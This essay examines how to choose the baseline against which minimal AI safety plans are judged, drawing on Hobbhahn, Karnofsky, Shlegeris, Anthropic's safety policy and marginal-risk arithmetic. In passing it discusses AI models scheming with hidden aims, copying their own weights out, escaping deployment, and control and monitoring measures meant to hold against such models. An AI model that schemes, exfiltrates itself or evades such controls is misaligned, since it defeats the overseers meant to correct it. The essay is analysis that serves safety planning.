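# Counterfactual baselines for judging minimal AI safety plans

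## Minimal safety plans and what they are compared with

A minimal AI safety plan is a short list of affordable measures that should lower the risk of catastrophe if very capable AI arrives soon and nobody stops building it. Researchers write such plans for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry mostly about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, but also about theft of a powerful model. People who agree on what a plan would achieve can still disagree about whether it does any good, because they compare it with different things.

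Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, posed the problem as a thought experiment in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He imagined being asked for a plan by a company that fully believes it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The company will carry out any plan he gives it, but will not accept more than three months' delay. By AGI he meant, roughly, an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability. He thought readers should give AGI by 2027 more than a 10% chance, and that this was reason enough to have a plan. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the philanthropic strategist Holden Karnofsky had already published their own lists of what to do, but Hobbhahn thought these were not detailed enough given the stakes.

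Hobbhahn says a developer should expect catastrophe unless it achieves at least two things. First, it must protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, including state-backed ones, and from a model that tries to copy itself out. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be scheming successfully, which means pursuing hidden aims that its developers can neither detect nor block. A developer that achieved both could use that AI for safety research, and Hobbhahn imagines it doing a century of human work in less than a year.

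The measures come in two layers, the first of which Hobbhahn considers indispensable. Developers should keep models reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real causes of what the models do, and they should monitor both the reasoning and the actions closely. They should prepare safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against them, which the field calls control. They also need better tests, tighter security and a much deeper understanding of how scheming arises. The second layer would still lower the risk substantially. It consists of improved versions of current training methods, continued basic research, openness about a company's safety reasoning, and a safety culture so strict that he thinks only militaries have it today, if anyone does. The measures vary in cost. To keep reasoning readable, he would have developers accept double the cost in normal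 applications and up to five times in high-stakes ones.

Hobbhahn doubts that his suggestions are "anywhere near sufficient", and he compares them to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. He offers them because he assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, that alignment research will produce no breakthrough, and that AGI will come from roughly the present kind of model. He also assumes that governments may turn a few voluntary commitments into obligations but will sign no major treaty, and that the United States and Britain will pass no large new law.

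He calls these assumptions conservative, and they are conservative as estimates of how much help is coming. But they also determine what the world looks like without his plan, before he has discussed any measures. Akash, a commenter on the post, found it plausible that governments would not react in time, but pointed out that anyone who assumes this will leave out work that might make them react, such as explaining the risks to senior officials or preparing proposals for when they become worried. He also didn't think inaction was a safe prediction, because ChatGPT had drawn the American government into AI policy more than many people had expected.

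### What "better than nothing" leaves out

Defending a modest plan as better than nothing does not show which of its recommendations would change what frontier developers do. They already take some safety measures. Hobbhahn comes close to this defence when he suggests that someone should estimate how much risk a given safety budget would remove "compared to not doing anything at all". In the same post, he supposes that some developers already run automated monitors against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Recommending a monitor changes nothing if a company would have built one anyway. He also guesses that companies do not normally give their security teams a new model about three months before release to strengthen the company's own defences. If he is right, recommending this early access would add something.

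Attempts to define harm have the same gap. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, say that an event causes harm when it causes an outcome worse than some default, and they accept that people will disagree about the default. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but sometimes misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. A patient whose tumour was missed dies. The family compares this with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Because they use different defaults, the family and the hospital can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

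In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm relative to a default action, which need not be "do nothing". Whoever is asking must choose the default before computing harm, much as someone measuring a drug's effect must choose what to compare it with. People can ask "Did the treatment harm the patient?" without stating a comparison because the setting usually supplies one. "Does this plan help?" has no such setting, so whoever asks it needs to state the comparison.

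A baseline is the state of the world with which one compares a plan to judge whether it helps or harms. British officials have to describe one whenever they propose significant public spending. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising such proposals, calls this baseline "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing. It includes whatever people and organisations would do for their own reasons, and whatever public bodies would do with their existing budgets.

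The other side of the comparison, "the plan", is also ambiguous. It can mean a document, the measures in the document, or a developer's adoption of those measures. Hobbhahn's post is a document, close monitoring is a measure, and adoption is a company hiring the team, paying for the computing power and acting on the alarms. An outside researcher's sketch can lower the risk only if a developer adopts its measures, however good they are. In the thought experiment, adoption is guaranteed because the imaginary company has promised in advance to do as Hobbhahn says. But he concedes that a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

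### The benefit as a subtraction

Once both sides are clear, the benefit of a plan is simple to define:

*benefit = risk under the baseline − risk with the plan*

Risk here is the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period. A positive result means the plan does better than the baseline.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk is 30% if developers do no safety work. It is 25% under default practice, meaning the safety work they would do without the plan and without being legally required to. It is 23% if they do what the law requires, 20% with the plan in full operation, and 10% if they pause.

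| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Risk with the plan | Benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 30% | 20% | +10 |
| Default practice | 25% | 20% | +5 |
| What the law requires | 23% | 20% | +3 |
| A pause | 10% | 20% | −10 |

The plan and the risk that remains after a developer adopts it are the same in every row. One person could score the plan at +10 and another at −10 even if they agree about every measure in it and how well each one works. Rival developers have no separate row because the figures cover the whole world, including whatever the rivals are doing.

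Any error in the baseline changes the plan's score by the same amount. If default practice leaves a risk of 21%, the plan reduces risk by one percentage point rather than five, and if it leaves 20%, the plan achieves no reduction. The UK government warns its officials that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes action look unduly attractive, and that underestimating them does the opposite. In AI, someone proposing a plan has some reason to overstate the risks of current practice, while a company that wants to avoid outside interference has reason to understate them.

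According to the same manual, officials should also usually report the outcome of each option in absolute terms, instead of setting business as usual to zero and giving only the differences. This is good advice here, because if a plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, reporting only that it is "five points better" makes it sound like a success and leaves out the one-in-five chance that remains.

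The scores in the table are for adopting the measures, and the document itself will usually score much lower. Its value is the value of adoption multiplied by how much publication raises the chance that a developer adopts the measures. If publication raises that chance by ten percentage points (another invented number), the developer would otherwise have kept to default practice, and the document has no other effects, then the document is worth a tenth of five points, or half a point.

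### Forecasts and standards

A baseline can be a forecast of what would happen without the plan or a standard for what ought to happen. So far the baseline has looked like a forecast, but the row for a pause can be read as a standard instead.

Philosophers know this distinction from the debate about coercion. To threaten people is to propose making them worse off if they do not comply, and to make them an offer is to propose making them better off if they do, so telling the two apart requires a baseline. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Robert Nozick with separating two baselines in 1969. The statistical baseline is the course of events one would normally expect, and the moral baseline is the course that morality requires. They often coincide, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a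 slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what usually happens but a threat relative to what ought to happen, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick let the preference of the person receiving the proposal decide between the baselines, and critics objected to giving preference that role. The rule would be hard to apply to AI in any case, since the people affected are the whole public and do not all prefer the same thing.

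The −10 in the table is ambiguous in this way. Read as a standard, it means that the plan falls ten points short of what developers should be doing. The plan could still lower the risk by five points from what it would otherwise have been. Read as a forecast, it means that the plan replaced a pause that would otherwise have happened, leaving the world ten points more dangerous. The plan is harmful only on the forecast reading, and anyone who claims it is harmful needs some evidence that the pause was coming.

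Hobbhahn relies on both uses. He forecasts that nobody will stop racing, and he judges his measures insufficient against a standard. He also switched from a forecast to a standard when Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that leaving out any first-layer measure would very likely bring catastrophe. Hobbhahn restated it as a claim about how much risk humanity should accept.

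The wording of a plan's objective makes a similar difference. The Green Book includes a "do minimum" option, which just meets a proposal's objectives. If the objective is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Hobbhahn's plan does not meet it, by his own account, and British officials would have to drop the plan from their shortlist. They would still keep business as usual on the list as the benchmark, even if they thought it completely unacceptable. If the objective is only to lower the risk, the plan qualifies if it lowers the risk at all.

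Standards are serious baselines too, because comparing an action only with a forecast can hide the harm it does. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb a camp it has not clearly identified. It bombs the camp, killing refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill anyway. Compared with a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, the bombing made no difference, yet it seems plain that the drone harmed the refugees. "It would have happened without us", an excuse frontier developers are often in a position to offer, is therefore weaker than it sounds. But if a standard is so demanding that every option anyone is likely to take fails it, it doesn't help in choosing among them.

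People who argue about minimal plans compare them with four things. The first is what the developer would do anyway, which requires a forecast and credits the plan only with the measures it adds. The second is the risk that rival developers create regardless, which is used to judge how much risk this company adds. The third is what the law requires. The law as written is a standard, and it is a forecast only to the extent that developers comply and regulators enforce it. The fourth is a pause, either by one developer alone or by all of them under an enforced agreement. A pause is a standard while nobody expects it to happen, and it becomes a forecast to the extent that it grows likely.

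## Comparing a plan with what the developer would otherwise do

Someone deciding whether to write a safety plan, or whether to take a job carrying one out, usually can't choose whether a company builds powerful AI, only whether it does so with their help. This is the best argument for using default practice as the baseline and counting only the measures a developer would not have carried out without the plan. This baseline also lets people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable work from the same list of measures, since they only have to agree that less risk is better.

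### A plan or a playbook

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) writes that people sometimes ask him what the plan is for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and that he doesn't much like the word "plan". To him, it implies that failure is almost certain unless somebody achieves several things that would not happen by themselves. That is true of starting a company, but he doesn't think it is true of AI risk. He prefers "playbook", meaning a set of plays any of which might help, so people can try several and do more of whatever works.

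Karnofsky described his view of the default in an earlier essay, *Success without dignity*. Even if the groups working on catastrophic risk from misaligned AI gain no more people or influence and discover nothing very surprising, he sees a "nontrivial" chance (more than 10%) of avoiding an AI takeover. The first AIs of roughly human ability could be easy to align or extremely hard to align, and he finds both outcomes plausible. He also expects companies to have ordinary reasons to do some of the relevant work. A company might search hard for bad behaviour in its models because it fears lawsuits, even if nobody there worries about a takeover.

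Hobbhahn's list is closer to a plan in Karnofsky's sense, since he expects catastrophe unless a developer meets both of his minimum goals.

The value of a modest measure also depends on how likely success is by default. Karnofsky was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk, and he described their disagreement using a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. A measure that doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) raises the chance of success from 1% to about 2% at the bottom of the curve, from 50% to 67% in the middle, and from 90% to about 95% near the top. People who think humanity is at the bottom will reasonably hold out for a miracle. Karnofsky thinks we may well be somewhere steeper, so he cares about ordinary improvements, including dull ones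 such as a good reputation with regulators.

Karnofsky's plays fall into four groups: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. For each, he asks what a small improvement on the status quo would do. In security, he thinks a handful of very good people could make a large difference, and that developers could probably make it at least difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful AI system. He reports the objection that companies can simply hire security professionals who have no special interest in catastrophic risk. He disagrees, but the objection is a sensible one to raise against any minimal plan, because developers may not need anyone to recommend a measure, even if it matters. He is warier of helping an AI company to succeed, which he calls the play with the greatest downside, and he discloses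 that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He expects society to handle AI risk badly, with imperfect security and standards that companies can game. But he compares these protections to a bednet with large holes. The holes don't show that the net is useless, let alone that the person under it will catch malaria.

### How careful will the developer be?

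Karnofsky's default is a guess about the whole world. A plan for a particular company needs a forecast of that company's conduct, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has described the range of possibilities. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguishes four "regimes", or levels of resources and willingness for reducing the risk:

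- In the *safety case* regime, developers are so careful that AI would pose very little risk overall if all of them behaved this way. Roughly, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model is trying pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably prevent developers from holding themselves to this.
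- A *rushed reasonable developer* takes the danger seriously but is in a huge hurry, so it can't put safeguards in place carefully or err on the side of caution.
- A *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- In an *existential war*, the developer's side is indifferent between an AI takeover and defeat by its enemy, and it should therefore accept much bigger risks.

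The same minimal plan would score differently at each kind of company. It adds nothing at a company that works to safety-case standards, because that company already does more than the plan requires. A rushed but reasonable company has gaps that a short list could fill and people who would read it. The unreasonable company leaves the most undone, but it will ignore most recommendations. Shlegeris concentrates on this last kind because he thinks safety planners too often assume a responsible developer with a comfortable lead.

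### Ten people at a careless company

In his scenario, ten people inside an AI company are really concerned about catastrophe from misalignment. The company talks about AI risk in general terms but does not take misalignment seriously, and it takes the possibility of a scheming model even less seriously. Like many startups, it mostly lets people do what they want, so the ten have some freedom. But they have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

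The ten have only a small share of the company's computing power, so their measures can't use much of it. The measures also have to be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will roll back anything that makes another team's job harder. A technique can be complicated only if the ten can handle the complexity themselves. Working through the scenario made Shlegeris keener on control research, since a single team can run many control techniques largely by itself.

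The ten people could do the same kinds of work as the staff of a responsible developer. They could collect evidence of danger to win more support, put safeguards in place, and do research towards a model that people could trust with more authority. Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero", and that ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company. This reasoning depends on the baseline, because at a company that would otherwise do almost nothing about misalignment, very little of what the ten achieve would have happened without them.

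By the same reasoning, extra staff are worth less at a more careful company. Safeguards may matter just as much there, but someone else will probably install them. A commenter on the post who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies usually recommends staying if the company has very few safety staff. The commenter made an exception for Anthropic, saying that many people there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway, so one more person adds much less.

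Shlegeris also wants people outside the careless company who are worried about catastrophe to prepare research that the ten can import. He expects them to far outnumber those inside during the dangerous period. If the careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risks from their own models. If it is level with several others, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to others.

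Comparing ten staff with none, however, shows the effect of staffing rather than the effect of a published plan. If the ten already work at the company, whatever they would have done on their own initiative is part of default practice. A plan written outside the company should be credited only with what it helps them do beyond that, perhaps by saving them months of design work or giving them a respectable document to show their managers.

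### How much could they get done?

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure reasoned that if the company has about a thousand researchers, ten of them would get 1% on headcount alone. They could win somewhat more because some of their projects, such as monitoring the company's own use of AI, are easy to justify on several grounds. Rohin Shah also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%. He argued that the ten's work doesn't normally need much computing power, and that the company presumably finds it less useful than what its other researchers do, or those researchers would already be doing it.

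Even the lower figure, 0.3%, is a large amount of computing power in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Three per cent of that is about 51,000 chips, and 0.3% is about 5,000.

OpenAI's history suggests that 3% is optimistic. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team to work on controlling the most dangerous AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing sources, that the team never received that much. Tech Brew later relayed the New Yorker's finding that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If a team with a public promise got so little, 1% would be a good result for ten people whom management merely tolerates.

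But Shah did not think the argument depended on computing power, since he believes people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of it. His main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone else's work undisturbed. He thought Shlegeris was underestimating how complicated large companies and their software are. Even getting information means bothering someone on another team. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers in a hurry move on as soon as something barely works, and will not risk breaking it unless they see a benefit.

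One commenter suggested that Shah was generalising from Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. Shah said he might be, but he was willing to bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, though a very well-chosen group might. A defender of the scenario agreed that at least a few of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

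Shah found one exception to his rule. The ten could review records of the company's internal AI use afterwards, so that nobody has to wait for approval. He thought this would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, especially if the ten combined it with analyses the company wanted anyway. Another commenter proposed safeguards that improve the main product, for example by catching jailbreaks. Measures like these would meet little resistance, but a company with a commercial reason to build a safeguard may well build it without any plan. The measures that add most are useful ones that a careless company would tolerate but would never introduce itself, and on Shah's account there are very few of those.

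### What the dispute implies for a plan's effect

If the measures in a plan work independently, its effect is roughly a sum over all of them:

*effect = sum of (chance of the measure with the plan − chance without it) × risk the measure removes*

Suppose that an automated monitor would remove two percentage points of risk, and that early access to new models for the security team would remove one. The developer is 90% likely to build the monitor anyway, and a plan raises this to 95%. It is only 10% likely to arrange early access, which the plan raises to 50%. The plan then earns 0.1 points for the monitor and 0.4 for early access, although the monitor is the more powerful safeguard. (All of these figures, and those in the next paragraph, are made up.)

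Shlegeris and Shah disagree mainly about how likely the careless company is to carry out a measure once the ten have proposed it. Suppose the full list would remove ten points of risk at such a company. If measures that one team can run by itself account for half of this, the ten could remove up to five points. If the company carries out only the checking of records after the event, and that is worth one point, the ten remove one point. Having the ten is better than having no one in both cases, but "much better" fits only the first. An estimate of a plan's value that assumes the company will carry out the whole list would be too high by a factor of two in the first case and ten in the second.

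A plan can also be additional for only a short time. If the company would have built the same safeguard a year later, the plan has brought it forward by a year. This could still matter a great deal if dangerous models arrived during that year.

### Pessimistic forecasts

The worse a company is expected to behave without a plan, the better the plan can look. *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, shows how bleak such a forecast can be. It mostly describes how they would like humanity to handle superintelligent AI, but Greenblatt and Larsen also drafted an alignment roadmap for less favourable conditions. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. It also assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards going ahead and will accept a large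 chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

Greenblatt and Larsen, who call the roadmap a very rough draft, say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows it. They still recommend it, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable than follow it. They guess that companies will increase their models' abilities too quickly and will never properly decide to let AIs manage further development. Instead, people will become too slow to follow what is going on.

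If companies would otherwise do even worse, it is coherent to recommend a plan that will probably fail. But the case for the roadmap then depends heavily on its forecast of how companies would behave.

Such forecasts are hard to get right, and they have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *Have we already lost?* (2026), whose writer helped draft the original proposal for safety frameworks (policies in which developers say what dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they then apply), says that voluntary commitments now seem unlikely to hold. It also reports that most developers' safety teams had survived, that many had grown, and that improvised alignment methods had gone further than some people expected. A forecaster who looked only at staffing might agree with the columnist Olson (2026), who likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error in *Anthropic,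 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI* page, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, which is more than one would expect from a company that cared nothing for safety. Companies also differ too much for one forecast to cover them all. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

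A pessimist can make a subtler mistake by forecasting negligence only for the world without the plan. For the monitor that removes two points of risk, an analyst might decide that the developer is careless and only 40% likely to build it unprompted, but still assume a 95% chance once the plan exists. The plan's credit for the same monitor then jumps from 0.1 points to 1.1. But a company that careless would probably ignore the plan as well, and if the plan raises the chance only from 40% to 45%, the credit falls back to 0.1. The roadmap faces the same difficulty, since it makes a large difference only if the company is responsible enough to follow it but unreasonable enough to do much worse without it. Such companies may exist, particularly if their leaders are willing but short of time or ideas. Anyone who credits a plan with a large effect should explain why the developer is one of them.

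Shlegeris partly avoids this difficulty, because he designs measures for a company that doesn't want them and asks what ten determined people could still put in place there. His forecast of negligence therefore counts both for and against his recommendations. This is also why Shah's objection is so damaging. If it is right, the careless company is still as dangerous as Shlegeris fears, but the ten people can no longer do most of what he hoped they could do about it.

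## Comparing a plan with what rival developers do

If a careful AI company's competitors will build dangerous models whatever it does, the company controls only part of the risk of a catastrophe. It may reasonably ask how much risk it adds to what its rivals would create without it. The amount it adds is its marginal risk, and the risk from its rivals alone is the baseline.

Developers now reason this way in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company was founded to leave the world in less danger from AI than it would face without Anthropic. This baseline is attractive because a catastrophe is equally bad whichever company causes it, so a company that stops at great expense protects nobody if a more careless one takes its place.

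### How Anthropic changed its baseline

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly judged itself by a fixed standard. In the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

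That standard already had an exception. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0 moved this reasoning from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change in February. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could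 have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

None of these reasons is strictly about rivals. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't build a required safeguard would have had to stop. Rivals matter because Anthropic thinks stopping alone could make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the field's pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument holds only if the remaining developers are noticeably less careful. If they are just as safe as the one that stops, the pause removes one source of risk and does little harm.

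### What Anthropic will do alone

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It includes a table of four dangerous capabilities, ranging from helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons to automating AI research. For each capability, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. Another lists what all frontier developers would have to do to keep the risk reliably low, but Anthropic does not promise to take those measures alone.

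For known chemical and biological weapons, the two columns are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep its existing filters and access controls, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

The two columns differ on automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the industry column, the developer must then give a strong argument that the model would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including powerful states and the developer's own chief executive. The developer must also argue that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's column instead lists ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic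 alignment tests, better testing of safeguards, and published reports with outside review. A company could do all of this and still have no convincing argument that its model is safe.

Anthropic does make three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a model that can automate research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. This promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
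- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The policy contains no promise for the case that prompted its rewrite, where competitors are close and careless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and it now says it would strongly consider doing so. Neither statement commits it to pausing, so an outsider can't tell from the policy what Anthropic would do in a close race.

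Anthropic's promise to copy improvements that take little time or money is the most useful one for somebody writing a minimal plan. If one competitor adopts such a measure and Anthropic lacks it, Anthropic has publicly committed to trying to match it. The argument about rivals is also weakest here, since competition hardly justifies skipping a safeguard that takes a few days, even if it may justify refusing to stop for a year.

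### Admitting that it isn't safe

The idea that competition might justify continuing to scale is as old as safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, helped popularise these frameworks in 2023 and allowed for an escape clause. A developer worried about less careful rivals could continue past the point its framework permitted, but only if it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Much of the clause's value lay in how awkward it would be for a company to admit this to its customers and government.

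The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets different conditions. The company may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer, with evidence to support that claim. It doesn't have to declare that continuing is unsafe. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set no such conditions. It said that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers use them, and that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

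Anthropic now has to disclose more than either of them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve it too.

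This is more informative than a bare admission, and it puts the decision before people who don't run the company day to day. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and if it concludes that the risk is moderate, the extra duties don't apply. It can also decide that the benefits justify a high risk, which METR's formula didn't allow. And because the reports appear months apart, the public may learn how Anthropic reached a decision only after the company has acted on it.

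### Five developers at 2% each

Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with judging each company only by what it adds. All the figures are invented. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%*

If one developer leaves and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 7.8%. Each of the five developers can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points, even though together they expose the public to a risk of almost one in ten.

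| Situation | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| All five developers at 2% | 9.6% |
| One leaves, the other four stay at 2% | 7.8% |
| One leaves, the other four rise to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One becomes careless (6%), the other four stay at 2% | 13.3% |
| One becomes careless (6%), the other four relax to 5% | 23.4% |
| All five halve their risk to 1% | 4.9% |

The comparison is even easier to pass if a company considers its share of the risk. With everyone at 2%, each developer increases the risk from the other four by about 24%. With everyone at 10%, the combined risk is 41%, but each developer looks better by this measure because it increases the risk from the other four by only about 19%.

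Standards can also fall step by step. If one developer becomes careless and its risk rises to 6%, the other four might let theirs rise to 5%, each pointing out that it is still safer than the careless one. The first developer's lapse would add less than four points to the combined risk, and the other four's responses would add another ten. A rule that a company must stay more protective than its worst rival would permit all of this. OpenAI also requires that lowering its safeguards not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition would block the decline only if OpenAI counted an increase of about two and a half points, the amount each company's relaxation adds, as meaningful.

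Assuming independence is generous in one respect, because it means that any one developer's departure would lower the combined risk. Suppose instead that all five use the same training method, and that there is a 2% chance it contains a flaw that would cause a catastrophe at any one of them. The combined risk is then only 2%, but no single departure would reduce it. Every developer could truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, though together they would be responsible for the full 2%.

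In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies state that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Each company treats the others' speed as fixed, although the others are partly responding to its own speed.

### The developers' reply

Amodei answers that a careful company changes how its rivals behave, an effect he calls a "race to the top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Safety techniques can also spread once somebody publishes them.

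The example shows how large this influence would have to be. Suppose the careful developer leaves, and without its influence the other four each rise from 2% to 2.5%. The combined risk is then 9.6%, the same as if it had stayed. So its presence makes the world safer if it lowers each rival's risk by more than about half a percentage point. Claiming that much influence isn't absurd, and Anthropic can point to the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own.

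But a company's influence could also make its rivals less safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, and that he considers its standard of safety "woefully inadequate" anyway. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If the other four would each be at 1.8% without the pressure of one more serious competitor, that competitor's departure would remove 2.6 points of risk rather than 1.8. Amodei also concedes that a company can raise others' safety standards to some extent without leading, so his argument supports staying near the front more than it supports being first.

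Even if he is right about Anthropic's influence, it doesn't follow that every decision to continue is safe. Anthropic could make the world safer than if nobody had founded it, and its next training run could still make things worse. Judging whether the company should exist therefore requires a different baseline from judging whether it should train a particular model.

A minimal plan should likewise be compared with the same company carrying on without it, so that the plan gets no credit for the good the company does by existing. Careless rivals limit what one company's plan can achieve, but the plan still has value. If it cuts one developer's risk from 2% to 1%, it removes about 0.9 points from the combined risk, whatever the other four do. If all five adopt it, the combined risk falls by almost five points.

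### If someone else would do it anyway

Replaceability is the claim that refusing to do something makes no difference because somebody else would do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

As a forecast about one company, this is less convincing than it sounds. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its closest replacements would be other American companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason against American developers all stopping while those states continue, but it gives much less reason to think any one of them is needed. Replacement may also be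 incomplete, because a rival that takes on some of the departing company's staff and customers won't necessarily do all the research that company would have done, or do it as soon.

Even if rivals would fully replace a developer that dropped out, philosophers disagree about whether this excuses taking part. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who counts only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for what others do. The same thought arises in the case of the drone that bombed refugees whom rebels were about to kill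 anyway.

Developers who say they are in George's position can fairly reply that the public cares more about surviving than about a company's integrity. But George would fill a post that exists whether or not he takes it, and his arrival wouldn't lead the weapons laboratory across the border to hire more chemists. A frontier developer adds a competitor to the race, so its excuse is weaker than George's, even if only consequences matter.

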